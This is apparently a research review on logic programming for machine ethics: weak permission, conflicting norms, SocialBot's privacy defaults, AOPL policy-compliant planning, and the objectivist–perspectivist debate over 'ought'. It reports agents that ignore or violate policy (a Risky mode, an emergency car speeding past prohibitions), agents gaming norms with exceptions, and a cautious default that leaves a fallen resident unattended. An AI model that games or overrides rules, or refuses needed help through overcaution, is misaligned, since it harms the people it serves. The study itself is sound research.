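In the middle row, the least obvious case, there is an emergency and neither rule is stronger, so r3 blocks the strong permission and r2 blocks the prohibition. Entering remains weakly permitted because the prohibition has failed. The control software can still act on that permission, but it now comes from a conflict between two rules, and a rule that requires a strong permission no longer applies.

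Writing a permissive rule can therefore make sense even where nothing forbids the act yet. Governatori and colleagues credit Bulygin with observing that permissive norms can keep future prohibitions from taking effect. However, the protection depends on how the rules are ranked, and somebody has to decide the ranking. It also lasts only while the permissive rule applies, so if the system deletes `emergency`, r2 no longer protects anything.

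### When two duties clash

The middle row of the table involves a permission and a prohibition. A harder case arises when two obligations conflict and neither is stronger. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires them to enter in an emergency. When both rules apply, neither obligation can be proved, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.

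Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, proved that a natural translation of such conflicts into a logic program does not give this result. In the notation used here, the core of the program for a conflict over p is:

```
obl(p)    :- not obl(-p).
obl(-p)   :- not obl(p).
permw(p)  :- not obl(-p).
permw(-p) :- not obl(p).
```

Here `obl` stands for obligation and `permw` for weak permission. Each obligation holds unless the other does. Governatori writes them this way because two unconditional obligations, `obl(p).` and `obl(-p).`, would violate a consistency constraint and leave the program with no answer set. His full program also derives an ordinary permission from each obligation, but this doesn't affect the argument.

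The first two rules form the same loop as `e :- not f.` and `f :- not e.`, so the program has two answer sets, one for each obligation. The set with `obl(p)` contains `permw(p)`, and the set with `obl(-p)` contains `permw(-p)`. Each weak permission is missing from one of the sets, so neither is a sceptical conclusion.

Under the well-founded semantics, every atom starts undefined. Each rule has a single condition, which is undefined, so its head stays undefined too. Applying the rules therefore changes nothing, and no atom becomes true. `obl(p)` can't be set to false while everything else stays undefined, because `obl(-p)` would then become true. The well-founded result therefore contains neither weak permission.

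The result is surprising because weak permission is supposed to hold whenever the contrary obligation is not derived, and `obl(-p)` is not a sceptical conclusion either. But the solver evaluates `not obl(-p)` separately in each answer set, and each of the two answer sets contains exactly one of the obligations, a different one in each.

Governatori concludes that approaches using these semantics "cannot offer a proper model of full deontic reasoning". This goes further than the theorem, which covers programs with the mutually blocking pair of rules. A programmer can write the conflict differently:

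```
obl(enter)  :- emergency, not quarantine.
obl(-enter) :- quarantine, not emergency.
```

If both facts are present, both obligations fail. With the usual rules for weak permission, the program has a single answer set, in which entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. But every obligation rule must list the conditions of every rule that might conflict with it. If the programmer overlooks a conflict, the problem returns.

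### The Sea Watch 3

Governatori illustrates the theorem with the Sea Watch 3, a non-governmental organisation's ship that was on a mission to rescue migrants in the Mediterranean in 2019. Maritime law obliges a vessel near another vessel in distress to assist it. An Italian decree banned the Sea Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in Italy's contiguous zone, a belt of sea beyond its territorial waters. In the form that the theorem covers, the two norms are:

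```
obl(assist)  :- distress, near, not obl(-assist).
obl(-assist) :- sea_watch, migrants, zone, not obl(assist).
```

Suppose the ship is near a migrant boat in distress, outside the zone. The decree does not apply, so the program has one answer set, in which the ship must assist and is therefore permitted to. If both vessels drift into the zone, the system adds a single fact, `zone`, and the program now has two answer sets, one with a duty to assist and one with a prohibition. It then yields neither a permission nor a prohibition, so assisting has gone from permitted to undetermined.

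New facts can therefore leave a permission undetermined as well as switch it on or off, which a designer could overlook. This differs from the breakdown after the quarantine because the Sea Watch program still has two answer sets, and any verdict that doesn't depend on the conflict is the same in both. An agent that has to act on the undetermined verdict needs a default.

The uncertainty also affects other duties. In Governatori's example, maritime law requires a vessel that is permitted to refrain from assisting to alert the authorities and keep clear of the rescue area. Suppose that the Sea Watch 3 alerted the authorities but stayed in the area and eventually helped. Whether it broke the rules depends on how one reads the conflict:

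- If no permission follows from the conflict, the rule about keeping clear does not apply. The ship was free to stay.
- If the conflict leaves the ship weakly permitted to refrain, the rule does apply. The ship had to leave, and it broke the law by staying.

The well-founded and sceptical readings of the program support the view that the ship was free to stay. Governatori also considers a differently worded rule, under which a vessel must keep clear if the obligation to assist does not hold. He suggests that the ship would then have to leave, because the conflict defeats that obligation. But a program would express the new condition as `not obl(assist)`, which is also the condition for weak permission to refrain. This condition holds in only one of the two answer sets, so the rewording does not change the sceptical conclusions.

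An Italian tribunal later ruled that maritime law prevailed over the decree in this case, although specialists disagreed about what the ship should do. When maritime law ranks above the decree, the duty to assist stands and the ship has no permission to refrain.

### Recovering the permission, and what it costs

Governatori and Rotolo (2025), in a longer version of *Deontic Argumentation*, propose a semantics in which weak permission does follow from a conflict. They work with structured argumentation, in which chains of rules form arguments that attack one another. Governatori had proved his result for this setting too. The standard grounded semantics accepts an argument only if already accepted arguments attack all its attackers. Two conflicting obligations attack each other, so neither is accepted. Each also attacks the weak permission to do the opposite, so the weak permissions are not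 accepted either.

The new semantics keeps a list of rejected arguments alongside the accepted ones. It rejects an argument from a rule as soon as there is an attacker whose premises are all accepted, even if the attacker is not accepted itself. It also includes an "imaginary" argument for the weak permission of every act, which it accepts once it has rejected every argument for the contrary obligation. For the Sea Watch 3 in the contiguous zone, this works as follows:

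1. The semantics accepts the facts.
2. It rejects the duty to assist and the duty not to assist, because each has an attacker with accepted premises.
3. It accepts the weak permission to assist and the weak permission to refrain.
4. If weak permission is enough for the rule about keeping clear, it accepts the duties to alert the authorities and keep clear.

Governatori and Rotolo intend the semantics to give exactly one result for any set of norms and to keep everything the grounded semantics accepts. Their worked examples are a better guide to implementing it than the formal definition, because one clause of the definition, taken literally, would make the semantics accept both conflicting obligations again after rejecting them.

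Their defence of the semantics comes from legal theory. If both obligations were in force, people would face a sanction whatever they did. If a court picked one of them, it would be applying a ranking that nobody could have known at the time, which violates the principle that laws should not be retroactive. So neither obligation is in force, and by definition both acts are weakly permitted. This is a good argument against enforcing either obligation, but the step to permission depends on the definition. Someone who wanted to leave the matter undetermined could accept everything before that step.

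Governatori and Rotolo limit the argument to norms from the same legal system. Norms from different systems do not cancel each other, and both obligations remain. It is not obvious whether international maritime law and a national decree belong to the same system. The tribunal ranked the two, which suggests that it treated them as if they did.

In the Sea Watch 3 case, the new semantics also permits the ship to assist, but the rule about keeping clear then requires it to leave the area where it could do so. The permission is therefore of little practical use, and the outcome is close to what the decree was meant to achieve. No contradiction arises in the logic because no rule connects assisting with being in the area.

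Another drawback is that people can incur sanctions because of an unresolved conflict between norms. Governatori and Rotolo's workshop version begins with a puzzle of this kind. One norm requires C and another forbids it, each with its own sanction, and a third requires D if C is permitted. Both conflicting norms are applicable, and a person does neither C nor D. Under the grounded semantics no obligation follows, so no sanction applies. Under the new semantics C is weakly permitted, so D is obligatory and the person faces the sanction for omitting it. If the third norm applied only when C was explicitly authorised, there would be no sanction under either semantics.

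The two semantics also differ in how an unresolved conflict affects other duties. Suppose the robot must switch on the light if it has a duty to enter, but a separate rule requires it to keep the light off at night. The duty to enter is in an unresolved conflict with the quarantine. The new semantics rejects the duty to enter and, with it, the duty to switch on the light, so the robot must keep the light off. Logicians call this ambiguity blocking. The grounded semantics propagates the ambiguity instead, so it also leaves open whether the light should be on. Governatori and Rotolo note that both approaches have support in legal reasoning but are generally incompatible.

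### Accepting either side

In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) take a different approach to incomplete information and conflicting norms, building on default logic. A rule in default logic has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a conclusion. The conclusion follows if the prerequisite can be proved and no justification can be proved false. A justification therefore works much like negation as failure.

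One of their examples is the Jewish norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes containing scripture, unless it is night. In a logic program, this would be:

`ought(tefillin) :- prays, male, not night.`

In Piazza and Sabatini's system, each step of a derivation carries a record of what the premises must entail and what they must not. The record for this norm lists `night` among the things they must not entail, so a reader can see that nightfall would cancel the duty.

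A default theory can have several extensions, which are sets of conclusions similar in role to answer sets. Piazza and Sabatini reason credulously, which means they accept a conclusion if it belongs to at least one extension. They argue that a sceptical approach would exclude viable obligations too early. On a credulous reading of the Sea Watch program's two answer sets, entering the zone adds a duty not to assist while the duty to assist remains. This reading preserves the conflict, whereas Governatori and Rotolo's semantics turns it into two permissions. But the captain cannot comply with both duties, and credulous reasoning alone does not determine which one to follow.

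Credulous conclusions in the default logic that Piazza and Sabatini use are semi-monotonic, which means that adding default rules never removes them, although adding facts can. For example, a man who prays in the afternoon keeps his duty to wear tefillin no matter how many default rules are added, but he loses it when night falls.

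## What have working systems shown when facts or rules are added?

An addition to an ethics program can be a fact about the situation, such as nightfall, or a new norm, such as an order from a resident's family. The two can look alike inside the program because some systems store norms as facts for a fixed set of rules to interpret. However, a sensor can confirm nightfall but not a norm. Most published demonstrations add norms, and few change a single fact about the situation while keeping everything else the same.

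### Lying to a murderer

Immanuel Kant held that you must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, and Benjamin Constant replied that you owe the truth only to people who deserve it. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, wrote answer-set programs for both positions and for an older one he took from Aristotle.

The Aristotelian program compares acts by their worst consequences. It contains the fact that telling the truth leads to a murder, and two rules that make lies and murders bad. In simplified form, they are:

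```
worse(lie, A)    :- not better(lie, A).
worse(murder, A) :- not better(murder, A).
```

The first rule makes a lie worse than anything it isn't listed as better than, and the second rule does the same for murder. The program doesn't rank the two against each other, so each comes out worse than the other. Half of the answer sets contain the decision to tell the truth and half contain the decision to lie, so neither decision is a sceptical conclusion.

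Ganascia then considered adding one line, `better(lie, murder).` With this line, the first rule no longer applies to the pair, and every answer set in which the speaker tells the truth disappears. The line is written as a fact, but it is a value judgement. Ganascia notes that the Aristotelian system offers no general principle to justify it.

In the program for Constant's position, adding a fact about the situation can reverse the verdict. The speaker should tell the truth unless the listener doesn't deserve it, and a listener doesn't deserve it if the worst consequence of the truth is worse than a lie. The program cannot derive that the listener is undeserving without the fact that the truth leads to a murder, so the speaker should tell the truth. Once that fact is added, every answer set contains the lie.

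The same fact does not change the Kantian program's verdict, because that program tests only whether people could still trust anyone if everybody adopted the speaker's rule of conduct. A fact can reverse a verdict only if the program's rules take it into account, and the three ethical theories differ in which facts matter.

### A robot that learns new morals

Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, use "moral updating" to mean adding new moral rules to those an agent already follows. The new rules may override the old ones. Their example is an animated story in which a robot must rescue a princess from a castle. Two bridges lead there, each with a guard whom the robot would have to kill. At first the robot attempts a rescue only if its chance of survival is above 0.6. The princess, unhappy with the results, then imposes two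 more rules.

| Moral rules | Guards, with the robot's chance of survival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| survive | ninja (0.7), giant spider (0.3) | the robot kills the ninja |
| survive; harm no human | the same | the robot abandons the rescue |
| survive; harm no human; save the princess at any cost | the same | the robot fights the spider and dies |
| the same three | ninja (0.7), stronger ninja (0.4) | the robot kills the weaker ninja |

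The ban on harming humans works much like the care robot's privacy rule. Slightly simplified, it is:

`expect_not(kill(X)) :- follow(gandhi_moral), human(X).`

The robot can consider killing a guard only if `expect_not` fails for that guard. Once it adopts the new moral rule, it can no longer consider killing the ninja. It can still consider killing the spider, but fighting it is too dangerous under the survival rule. The third rule then overrides the survival rule, but the ban on harming humans still applies.

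In the last row, the moral rules are unchanged, but a second human replaces the spider, so the robot can no longer save the princess without harming a human. It kills one, although nobody has withdrawn the ban. The later rule takes precedence because the programmers ranked the rules in advance, not because it is later. They included a line that suspends the ban whenever the robot has to resolve a conflict.

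Saptawijaya and Pereira's *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* describes a later version of the story about the robot and the princess, built with their system QUALM. Each of the robot's own moral rules has a name and is in force only while that name is in the fact base. For example, adding `#rule(knight)` switches on the duty to save the princess at any cost. The princess can therefore give the robot a new norm by adding a fact, but only if a programmer has written the rule in advance.

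In another case from the same chapter, only the situation changes. An agent in fog diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The side track appears to be straight, so the man's death is a side effect of saving the five. The program tests this with a counterfactual and classes the diversion as permissible under the doctrine of double effect, which can allow harm as a side effect but not as a means. When the fog lifts, the agent sees that the track loops back towards the five and that only the man's body can stop the trolley, so with `foggy` false, the program classes the diversion as impermissible.

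Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, criticised Pereira and Saptawijaya's approach because the programmer has to specify the ethical character of each outcome and write a different program for each case. They proposed a customer-service chatbot that learns its rules from labelled examples. In the first example, an answer presents a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence, and the trainer labels it unethical. From this the system learns a rule that is far too broad:

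`unethical(V) :- answer(V).`

The second example is an acceptable answer with supporting evidence. The system revises its rule so that an answer is unethical only if a fact records that evidence is lacking. The new case therefore changes a rule, not just a fact as in the fog example. The revision also reverses the chatbot's default. The first rule classed every answer as unethical, but the second allows an answer if no facts about its evidence are recorded. Dyoub and colleagues tried the method on a small set of examples they had made up.

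### SocialBot and the two defaults

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, describe SocialBot, which they developed to answer questions about people's preferences without revealing what those people want to keep private. Users can add norms in simple English while the system is running. SocialBot stores each statement of a norm with a time stamp, the behaviour it covers, the context in which it applies, and whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible.

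SocialBot consults these norms only to check whether a plan it already has is permitted. An obligation therefore has the same effect as a permission. If a user called Karli tells SocialBot that it must share her medical records with her children, it may share them when the children ask, but it won't seek the children out.

The system needs a default for acts that nobody has mentioned. Permissive closure treats them as permitted, which is weak permission, and prohibitive closure treats them as forbidden. Olson and colleagues give a pair of rules for each. In simplified notation, permissive closure looks like this:

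```
impermissible(B) :- prohibition(P), covers(P, B), not defeated(P, B).
permissible(B)   :- not impermissible(B).
```

Prohibitive closure exchanges the roles:

```
permissible(B)   :- permission(P), covers(P, B), not defeated(P, B).
impermissible(B) :- not permissible(B).
```

A norm covers a behaviour B only if its context also holds. When a permission and a prohibition both cover B, the result depends on how broad they are and sometimes on which came first:

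| How the two norms compare | Which one prevails |
|---|---|
| they cover the same acts | the later one |
| the permission is narrower | the later one |
| the prohibition is narrower | the prohibition |
| they overlap, and neither includes the other | the prohibition |

Suppose Karli says, "Do not share my medical records," and later adds that SocialBot may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The permission is narrower and later, so it creates an exception. If she makes the same statements in the opposite order, the broad prohibition cancels the permission. But if she permits sharing her medical records in general and forbids telling her husband about her prescriptions, the prohibition holds in either order. The order in which facts arrive can affect the final verdict here, unlike in the care-robot program, because the facts include time stamps.

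The default determines which kind of first statement makes a difference:

| What Karli has said about her prescriptions | Permissive closure | Prohibitive closure |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | sharing permitted | sharing forbidden |
| "You may share them" | still permitted | now permitted |
| "Do not share them" | now forbidden | still forbidden |

The first statement that has any effect withdraws a permission under permissive closure and grants one under prohibitive closure. Under either closure, adding a permission can never make an act forbidden, and adding a prohibition can never make one permitted.

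Facts about the situation can have the same effects. Suppose Karli, who is single, says that SocialBot may tell her husband about her prescriptions. Under prohibitive closure, this permission has no effect until she marries and the fact base names her husband. SocialBot may then tell him without any new statement from Karli. Under permissive closure, SocialBot would have been allowed to tell him all along.

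Olson and colleagues prove four theorems about conflicts between norms under prohibitive closure, and state that these also hold under permissive closure, except when nobody has stated any norms. The theorems concern a single permission and a single prohibition. With more statements, the two defaults can disagree even about an act that the user has addressed. Suppose Karli makes four statements in this order:

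1. Do not share my medical records.
2. Do not share anything with my husband.
3. You may share my prescriptions.
4. You may share things with my husband.

Under permissive closure, SocialBot may now tell her husband about her prescriptions, because statement 3 defeats statement 1 and statement 4 defeats statement 2. Under prohibitive closure it may not. A single permission would have to survive both prohibitions, but statement 3 only overlaps with statement 2, and statement 4 only overlaps with statement 1, so the prohibition prevails in both cases. Prohibitive closure is therefore stricter than it would be if it only prohibited actions that no statement covers.

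### The SocialBot test

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot under prohibitive closure on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, built to cover all the types of conflict in different combinations. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two norms, then a second user asks what the first user likes. SocialBot's response matched the researchers' hand-labelled correct response every time.

In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then permits it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct response is that SocialBot can't say. Although the permission came later, it isn't narrower than the prohibition, because it covers telling anyone about juice. The two overlap, so the prohibition prevails. If Plato had permitted SocialBot to share his preferences about juice with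 Socrates specifically, it could have mentioned the juice.

The perfect score is good evidence that the software implements the rules, including the translation from English into logic, but weaker evidence that the rules capture what people mean. Plato may well have intended his remark about juice as an exception for Socrates too, and this cannot be determined from the labels because the researchers wrote both the labels and the rules. They acknowledge that inferring someone's beliefs about norms from their statements involves estimation. Their statistical test compares SocialBot only with random guessing among five responses, which is easy to beat.

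They also list several limitations. The test involved only one action, sharing preferences, and no real conversations, although they have begun to collect some. The method handles one person's norms at a time, so it cannot weigh Karli's wishes against her husband's. It assumes the system knows enough to recognise, for example, that a prescription is part of a medical record. It also ignores interactions between obligations and optional acts. Each dialogue ended with a single question, so readers can see the effect of an added norm only by comparing dialogues.

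### Policies that leave some acts unclassified

A policy language can also do without either default. Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, AOPL, in 2008. Its rules can derive `permitted(e)` or `-permitted(e)` for an action e, and can also require the agent to perform or refrain from an action. The word "normally" marks a rule as defeasible. Strict rules override conflicting defeasible rules, and a policy writer can rank defeasible rules against each other.

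Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, use AOPL for agents that plan their actions. With respect to permissions, an action belongs to one of three classes:

- It is strongly compliant if the policy derives `permitted(e)`.
- It is non-compliant if the policy derives `-permitted(e)`.
- It is underspecified if the policy derives neither.

An underspecified action is weakly permitted, and a strongly compliant action is strongly permitted. AOPL assesses obligations separately. An agent complies with its obligations if it does everything it is obliged to do and nothing it is obliged not to do.

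One of Tummala and Inclezan's test domains is a building with nine rooms, some of which may be on fire or contaminated. Normally the agent must not enter a burning room, but it may if it has protective equipment. Written as permissions, the two rules are:

```
d: normally -permitted(enter(R)) if fire(R)
r: permitted(enter(R)) if fire(R), equipment
```

A single fact can then move the action of entering a room from one class to another:

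| Facts that hold | Class of entering the room |
|---|---|
| neither | underspecified |
| `fire` | non-compliant |
| `fire`, `equipment` | strongly compliant |
| `equipment` | underspecified |

If the fire goes out while the agent is wearing its equipment, entering the room becomes underspecified again, because the permission applied only to burning rooms. The care robot's program returned "permitted" both before anything had happened and after the emergency lifted the privacy rule. AOPL would distinguish these two cases if the policy had a rule permitting entry in emergencies.

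The original policy states the fire rule as an obligation not to enter. In AOPL, an obligation not to do something doesn't automatically make it impermissible, and permission to do it doesn't automatically cancel the obligation. Unless the policy writer connects the two, the same action can be strongly compliant with the permissions and still violate an obligation.

A new fact can also take an action out of all three classes. If the equipment rule were also defeasible and the two rules were unranked, a fire would give the equipped agent's program two answer sets, one with a permission to enter and one with a prohibition. Tummala and Inclezan regard this ambiguity as a flaw in the policy and leave it for future work.

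"Underspecified" means that no rule applies to an action, not that a fact is missing. AOPL assumes a complete description of the situation, in which every property is either true or false. If nobody has detected the fire and the description therefore contains "no fire", entering the room is underspecified, although the real situation calls for a prohibition.

### Safe, Normal and Risky agents

An agent still has to decide what to do about underspecified actions. In 2023 Harders and Inclezan defined three behaviour modes for this:

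- A Safe agent never chooses a non-compliant action. It prefers the plan with the highest percentage of strongly compliant actions, and among equals the shortest.
- A Normal agent also avoids non-compliant actions, but looks for the shortest plan first and considers the percentage of strongly compliant actions second.
- A Risky agent takes the shortest plan and ignores the policy.

If a short route passes through a room the policy doesn't cover, and a longer route uses only explicitly permitted actions, the Normal agent takes the short route and the Safe agent takes the long one. If a new fact then makes entering the room non-compliant, the Normal agent has to change its route, but the Safe agent doesn't because its route already avoids the room.

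Tummala and Inclezan wanted to distinguish better from worse violations, which the Risky mode treats alike, so they assigned penalties of one to three points to most violations and introduced two new modes. The fact `emergency` makes the agent minimise time first and penalties second, and `non_emergency` reverses these priorities.

In their example, a self-driving car has to cross a small town. With `non_emergency`, it takes 67 units of time, waits for a stopped school bus and incurs no penalty. With `emergency`, it takes 30 units, drives into a street marked "Do not enter", breaks the speed limit on every stretch and collects 15 penalty points. This is close to a test of changing a single fact, but the fact changes only the car's priorities, and speeding is non-compliant in both modes. For the care robot, `emergency` removed the prohibition itself, whereas the car violates prohibitions that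 still hold, and its output lists each violation.

For rules that protect people, Tummala and Inclezan replaced this trade-off with an absolute requirement, so the car must stop for pedestrians and school buses even in an emergency. In one scenario, pedestrians are crossing at the end of the first stretch of road. The car stops for them, while a Risky agent under the earlier system drives on. Before stopping, however, the car travels at 85 mph where the speed limit is 25, because the requirement covers only the rules that the designers marked as protecting people, and they did not mark the speed limit.

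The experiments compared the new system with the earlier one on 14 scenarios in the building and 13 in traffic. In the building, both systems produced plans of the same length, but the new system found them in less than half a second, while the earlier one took two to four seconds. In six of the 14 building scenarios, the emergency plan was shorter than the compliant one. The largest difference was between a three-step emergency plan and a ten-step compliant plan.

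In traffic, the new system's emergency plans were longer than the Risky ones in six of the 13 scenarios, because the car stopped for people. Planning also took longer, since the system had to choose a speed for every stretch of road:

| Traffic scenarios | Earlier system | New system | New system, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten with six possible speeds | 0.6–1.8 s | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s |
| three with eleven possible speeds | 0.6–1.2 s | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s |

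The improved version ignores rules about actions the car cannot physically take at that moment. Even this version would be too slow for a real car that had to replan when a pedestrian stepped into the road. The tables compare complete scenarios, so they don't isolate the effect of adding one fact, such as the presence of pedestrians, to an otherwise identical scenario.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, adds both facts and rules to one agent. A simulated robot learns by trial and error to deliver a package across a bridge, from which people sometimes fall into the water. If the robot has a default rule that a person in the water is a reason for a rescue, adding the fact that someone has fallen in obliges it to interrupt the delivery. Without this rule, the robot continues the delivery. A "moral judge" then tells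 it that it had a reason to help, and the system adds the rule. In Dargasz's simulations, the robot learned such rules from feedback and acted on the resulting obligations. Learning also creates a risk that agents will learn to game norms that have exceptions, which Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls norm avoidance.

### Needless refusal or unnoticed harm?

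Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure as the default for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and permissive closure for simple ones, such as walking or sitting. This is sensible advice, but the choice should also depend on what happens when a relevant fact or norm is missing, and whether anybody would notice.

For a system like SocialBot, prohibitive closure is clearly better than permissive closure. Under permissive closure, a missing prohibition lets the agent do something it shouldn't. The program returns "permitted", as it would if someone had considered the act and found nothing wrong with it. If SocialBot worked this way, Karli might not learn that it had shared her prescriptions until after the other person knew about them, and a later prohibition couldn't undo that. Under prohibitive closure, a missing permission leads to a refusal, which the person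 asking sees at once and Karli can lift with one sentence.

The care robot is a harder case. Suppose it may enter a bedroom only when the program can derive a permission, and the only rule that grants one requires `emergency`. If a resident falls and the sensor is broken, the robot stays outside. The harm goes unnoticed under this cautious default because nobody asked the robot to enter, so nobody sees a refusal. Permissive closure would at least let the robot look in on its rounds, though the resident would have less privacy.

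Prohibitive closure also works only if the agent can safely do nothing. SocialBot always can, because it consults its norms only before carrying out a plan. But in a moving car, braking and driving on can both be dangerous, and prohibitive closure forbids both if no permission covers either.

AOPL's third class shows where a policy has gaps, but the agent still has to act. Neither the Safe nor the Normal mode rules out underspecified actions, so both treat the absence of a rule as permission when no better plan is available. A designer who wants certain acts to require explicit permission has to add that requirement. It can be added for individual acts, just as a programmer can apply the closed-world assumption to some statements and not others. For example, the designer could require permission for disclosing a medical record but not for knocking on a door.

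It is still unclear how serious each default's drawbacks are in practice. Olson and colleagues ran SocialBot only under prohibitive closure, so their test doesn't show how many refusals permissive closure would have avoided or how many secrets it would have revealed.

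## Was the earlier permission a mistake?

Suppose the care robot's fact base is empty at 14:00. The program derives `permitted(enter)`, and the robot goes into the bedroom, collects the laundry and leaves. At 14:05 the system adds `private.` to the fact base, and the program derives `forbidden(enter)`. The robot is now forbidden to go in again, but was it wrong to go in the first time?

That depends on what "permitted" meant at 14:00. It could have meant any of these:

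- No known prohibition: the program could not derive a prohibition from the facts it had.
- No prohibition: the rules, applied to the facts as they really were, did not forbid the act.
- Authorisation: somebody entitled to allow the act had allowed it.

The program's output establishes only that there was no known prohibition. Nothing that happens at 14:05 can contradict this, because it describes the fact base at 14:00, which was empty. The claim that there was no prohibition could still turn out to be false, if the room was already private when the robot went in.

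A later prohibition can end or outrank a permission, but it does not change the fact that the permission was given. If the care plan lets the robot collect laundry every afternoon and a later rule forbids this, the earlier collections were still authorised, with two exceptions. The permission does not cover an earlier act if its conditions were not met at the time, as when a rule allows entry in an emergency and the alarm was false. It also does not cover the act if a later decision cancels the permission retroactively.

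### Learning a fact or recording a change

The resident may have asked for privacy at 13:30, but a busy nurse didn't record this new fact until 14:05. Or the resident may have asked at 14:05.

The standard account of this difference is Katsuno and Mendelzon's *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). Revision incorporates new information about a world that has not changed, while update changes a knowledge base to reflect a change in the world, such as a company raising an employee's salary by 5 percent. Researchers had been judging all such operations by one set of postulates, published by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson in 1985, which includes the requirement that the new fact follow from the revised knowledge base. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that no single set suits every application, and that these postulates must be changed drastically to describe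 update.

What a robot can conclude from a new fact depends on whether the fact comes from an observation or an action. Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of two bedroom doors is open, but not which. If a camera shows that door 1 is open, the robot can conclude that door 2 is shut. If a nurse instead makes sure that door 1 is open, the robot learns nothing about door 2. Door 2 may have been the open one, in which case both are open now.

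The care robot's program has no way to express this. Whichever history is true, the fact base at 14:05 is {`private`} and the program derives the same new verdict. That is fine for deciding whether the robot may enter now. To ask about 14:00, the rules need a time:

```
forbidden(enter, T) :- private(T), not emergency(T).
permitted(enter, T) :- time(T), not forbidden(enter, T).
```

Here `time(T)` lists the moments to consider. If the room has been private since 13:30, the system should add both `private(1400)` and `private(1405)`. If the room became private at 14:05, only `private(1405)` is correct.

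| Claim | Private since 13:30 | Private from 14:05 |
|---|---|---|
| entering is forbidden at 14:05 | true | true |
| there was no prohibition at 14:00 | false | true |
| there was no known prohibition at 14:00 | true | true |

Deleting a fact is ambiguous in the same way. If the system deletes `emergency` because a nurse has dealt with a fall, the robot was permitted to enter during the emergency. If it deletes `emergency` because the sensor was faulty, there was never an emergency, and the robot walked in on someone who wanted to be alone.

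An update leaves the earlier permission intact, but after a revision it is harder to say what went wrong. Given the real facts, the robot broke the privacy rule, but it had no information showing that it was doing so. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in that position has done what they ought not to do.

### Jackson's doctor

Objectivists, such as G. E. Moore and Judith Thomson, hold that what you ought to do depends on all the facts, including those you can't know. Perspectivists, also called subjectivists, hold that it depends on the information you have. The dispute also covers permission, if an act is permitted unless you ought to refrain from it.

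Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, defends perspectivism with a case by Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Obviously she should give him drug A. Yet an objectivist has to say she ought to give him whichever of B and C is the cure.

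Moore had replied to worries about ignorance by pointing out that people can justifiably believe an act is right even if they turn out to be wrong. That doesn't help Jill, who knows that drug A is not the best choice in light of all the facts. Kiesewetter adds that a rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do. An objectivist Jill would therefore have to rule out drug A and take a 50 percent risk of killing John to cure a rash. Fox argues more generally that a normative theory must at least sometimes be able to guide action correctly, and that objectivism never can.

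Objectivists usually answer by separating what people ought to do from what they deserve blame for. They say Jill would be to blame if she gave B or C, but it doesn't follow that she ought to give A. This distinction is useful for judging an act afterwards, but it doesn't tell Jill which drug to choose. Perspectivists also have some trouble giving guidance. Many utilitarians who want a usable theory tell people to maximise expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, but Feldman argues that this doesn't answer the charge of impracticality either.

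### The miners and the adviser

The best argument for objectivism comes from advice. Kolodny and MacFarlane develop it in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), using a case from Parfit's unpublished manuscript *What We Together Do* (1988) and, before that, from Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft.

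| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| block shaft A | all saved | all drown |
| block shaft B | all drown | all saved |
| block neither | one drowns | one drowns |

The rescuers conclude that they ought to block neither shaft. Then someone who knows where the miners are tells them, "No, you ought to block shaft A." This sounds like a correction, but if "ought" depends on the rescuers' information, they were already right and the adviser is wrong. Giving "ought" two senses doesn't help, because the adviser and the rescuers would then be talking about different things, and the "No" would make no sense.

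Kolodny and MacFarlane also show that two senses would not be enough. In a variant, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow. Leaving both shafts open would either save everyone or drown everyone, while blocking shaft A would cost exactly one life wherever the miners are. The adviser says that the rescuers ought to block shaft A, though this is not the best choice given either all the facts or what the rescuers know. This situation is ordinary for a care robot, whose central server may have data on where the nurses are but not on what the resident wants.

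Kiesewetter replies that the relevant information is what the agent has when the time comes to act. An adviser who speaks in time changes that information, so "you ought to block shaft A" is literally true. If the rescuers can't hear the adviser, the statement is false, and they ought to block neither shaft. I see no easy way for an objectivist to make this second verdict look absurd, since nobody wants the rescuers to guess.

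On this view, what someone ought to have done depends only on the information available at the time, so the fact the robot received at 14:05 does not make the entry at 14:00 wrong.

The miners case also contains a paradox. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A, and that if the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts their conclusion. Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by giving up modus ponens, the rule that takes you from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", for conditionals of this kind. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, argues that the paradox can be solved without giving it up. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2025) is a recent attempt to account for the same behaviour of "ought".

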